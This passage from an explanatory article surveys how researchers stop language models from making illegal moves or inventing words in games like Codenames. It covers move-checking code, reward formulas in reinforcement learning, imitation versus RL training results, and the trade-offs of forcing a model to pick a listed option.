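Lou and colleagues also describe a filter that lists the legal moves and lets the model rank them, which would avoid retries, but they mostly tested the version that checks moves. In another experiment, they let the code choose every move instead of the language model. The code made no illegal moves in the sixteen single-player games and scored 0.870 on average, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Running it cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. In Codenames, it is harder to replace the model's knowledge of words with code.

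Safeguards were also common among the best entries in the MindGames competition. *MINDGAMES* lists the top three in each of four rankings, and eight of those twelve entries enforced the structure of their output. In Codenames, the code that STARS's agent wrote also filtered out clues that might point to the assassin or the opponent's words. The rankings can't show how much these safeguards helped, because they don't compare the same agents with and without them.

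### Training models to stay on the board

Training changes the model itself, so the program doesn't have to intervene during play. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames. Each board had two to six target words, two to six words to avoid, and no neutral or assassin words. The model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

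Let *T* be the set of targets, *N* the non-targets, *S* the whole board and *G* the guesses. The reward formula is

|*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*| − |*N* ∩ *G*| / |*N*| − |*G* \ *S*| / |*G*|.

The last term is the share of guesses that aren't on the board. Suppose there are four targets and four non-targets, and the model guesses two targets, one non-target and one invented word. The formula gives 2/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.

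In practice, however, this answer would score −1. Before applying the formula, the program checks that every guess is on the board, and an answer that fails any check gets −1. An answer with one invented word therefore gets the same score as one that guesses all four non-targets and nothing else. Because this check comes first, the last term of the formula never affects a guess by the model in training. The term could matter when that model gives the clue and Gemini 2.5 Flash guesses, because a word invented by Gemini would lower the score of the model in training. The checks also give −1 to a spymaster that names an invented target.

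The harsher penalty may make less difference than it seems to, because the training measures each reward relative to the average and spread of the rewards for all 32 answers. If 31 answers score the same and one with an invented word scores lower, that answer ends up about 5.5 standard deviations below the average, however large the gap. The size of the penalty matters more when the other answers also differ in quality.

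Deshpande and colleagues didn't report how often the models invented words before and after training. They tested the models on ten sets of creativity tasks and four sets of reasoning tasks, including 652 Connections puzzles. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 47.2% of the puzzles, down from 50.8%. It broke the puzzle's rules 17 times, up from 7 before training, mainly by putting one word in two groups, which doesn't count as inventing an item because the word is in the grid.

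The researchers blame the lower score on longer reasoning that led to more rule violations. With reasoning turned off, the original and trained models both solved 27.3% of the puzzles. But the drop from 50.8% to 47.2% is 23 puzzles, so ten extra violations can't explain all of the drop if the violation counts cover the whole test. The result suggests that penalising unlisted words in one game doesn't teach a model to follow every rule about a list. The researchers suggest that the simplified game gave the model too little practice with constraints.

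#### Imitation and practice

In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on seven clembench games, including Taboo and Wordle. They then tested the models on new boards of those games and on different games, including Codenames. In imitation training, a model learned to reproduce transcripts of successful play. In reinforcement learning, it played each game eight times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The table gives the share of games each model completed without a game-ending rule violation, and its score on a separate instruction-following test.

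| Model | Training | Games used in training | Other games | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 58.5% | 54.5% | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | imitation | 70.5% | 50.6% | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reinforcement learning | 57.6% | 67.4% | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 64.6% | 82.3% | 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | imitation | 81.6% | 85.6% | 79.4 |

For the small model, imitation improved rule-following only in familiar games and made the model worse at following other instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the share of completed games by 13 percentage points in games the model hadn't trained on, with almost no loss in general instruction-following. Horst and colleagues suggest that imitation ties a model to the formats of particular games, while reinforcement learning teaches it to follow instructions more generally. They didn't try reinforcement learning on the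 larger model because of the cost.

These figures cover every kind of broken rule and average Codenames with other games, so they don't show whether the models invented fewer words. In Hakimov and colleagues' experiment, invented words were the reason for only ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 62 aborted games. The share of completed games could therefore rise considerably even if the models invented words just as often.

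Training can also discourage valid moves if both teammates are given a loss for one player's mistake. *MINDGAMES* describes how the team In2AI avoided this when training its competition-winning Qwen3-8B model. If a spymaster gave a valid clue and the operative's answer was unreadable, the system penalised only the operative and left the clue out of the training data.

### What a forced choice can hide

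Forcing a model to make a legal choice removes the visible error, but not the misreading or neglected instruction that may have caused it. In the fruit game, a constraint would have stopped Qwen2.5-7B from guessing "orange", but the board had no fruit left. The model would have had to name an unrelated word, which could have been the assassin. Passing was the better move, so the allowed outputs should include it. Nguyen and colleagues' proof likewise holds only if the constraint allows the right answer.

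An invented item can also be a useful warning. If the agent that made up an identifier for a factory's bonding station had been restricted to listed identifiers, it might have picked a different station's. Its report would then have contained real data about the wrong machines, which is harder to notice than an empty search result.

A developer can force a legal choice and still record signs that the model would have chosen something else. A program that retries can record the rejected answer, and one that blocks tokens can record how much probability the allowed tokens had before blocking. In the three-word example, "gan" had only about 1.6% of the probability after "or", which suggests that the model was about to write something else. However, a low probability can also reflect a harmless difference in wording, and a model that misreads the board may assign high probability to a wrong word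 that is on it.

In many applications, however, a legal choice matters most. Software that sorts complaints into twenty categories can't use a twenty-first, but staff can redirect a complaint that lands in the wrong category. A game also can't continue until the player makes a legal move. The objection carries more weight when a wrong but legal choice can do serious harm, as in a medical diagnosis. In such cases, the list needs an option such as "none of these", and a person should review doubtful cases.

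Replacing every invented guess or target with a listed word would probably have modestly raised the win rate of the nine open-weight models in Hakimov and colleagues' Codenames experiment, from 29% to about 32%.
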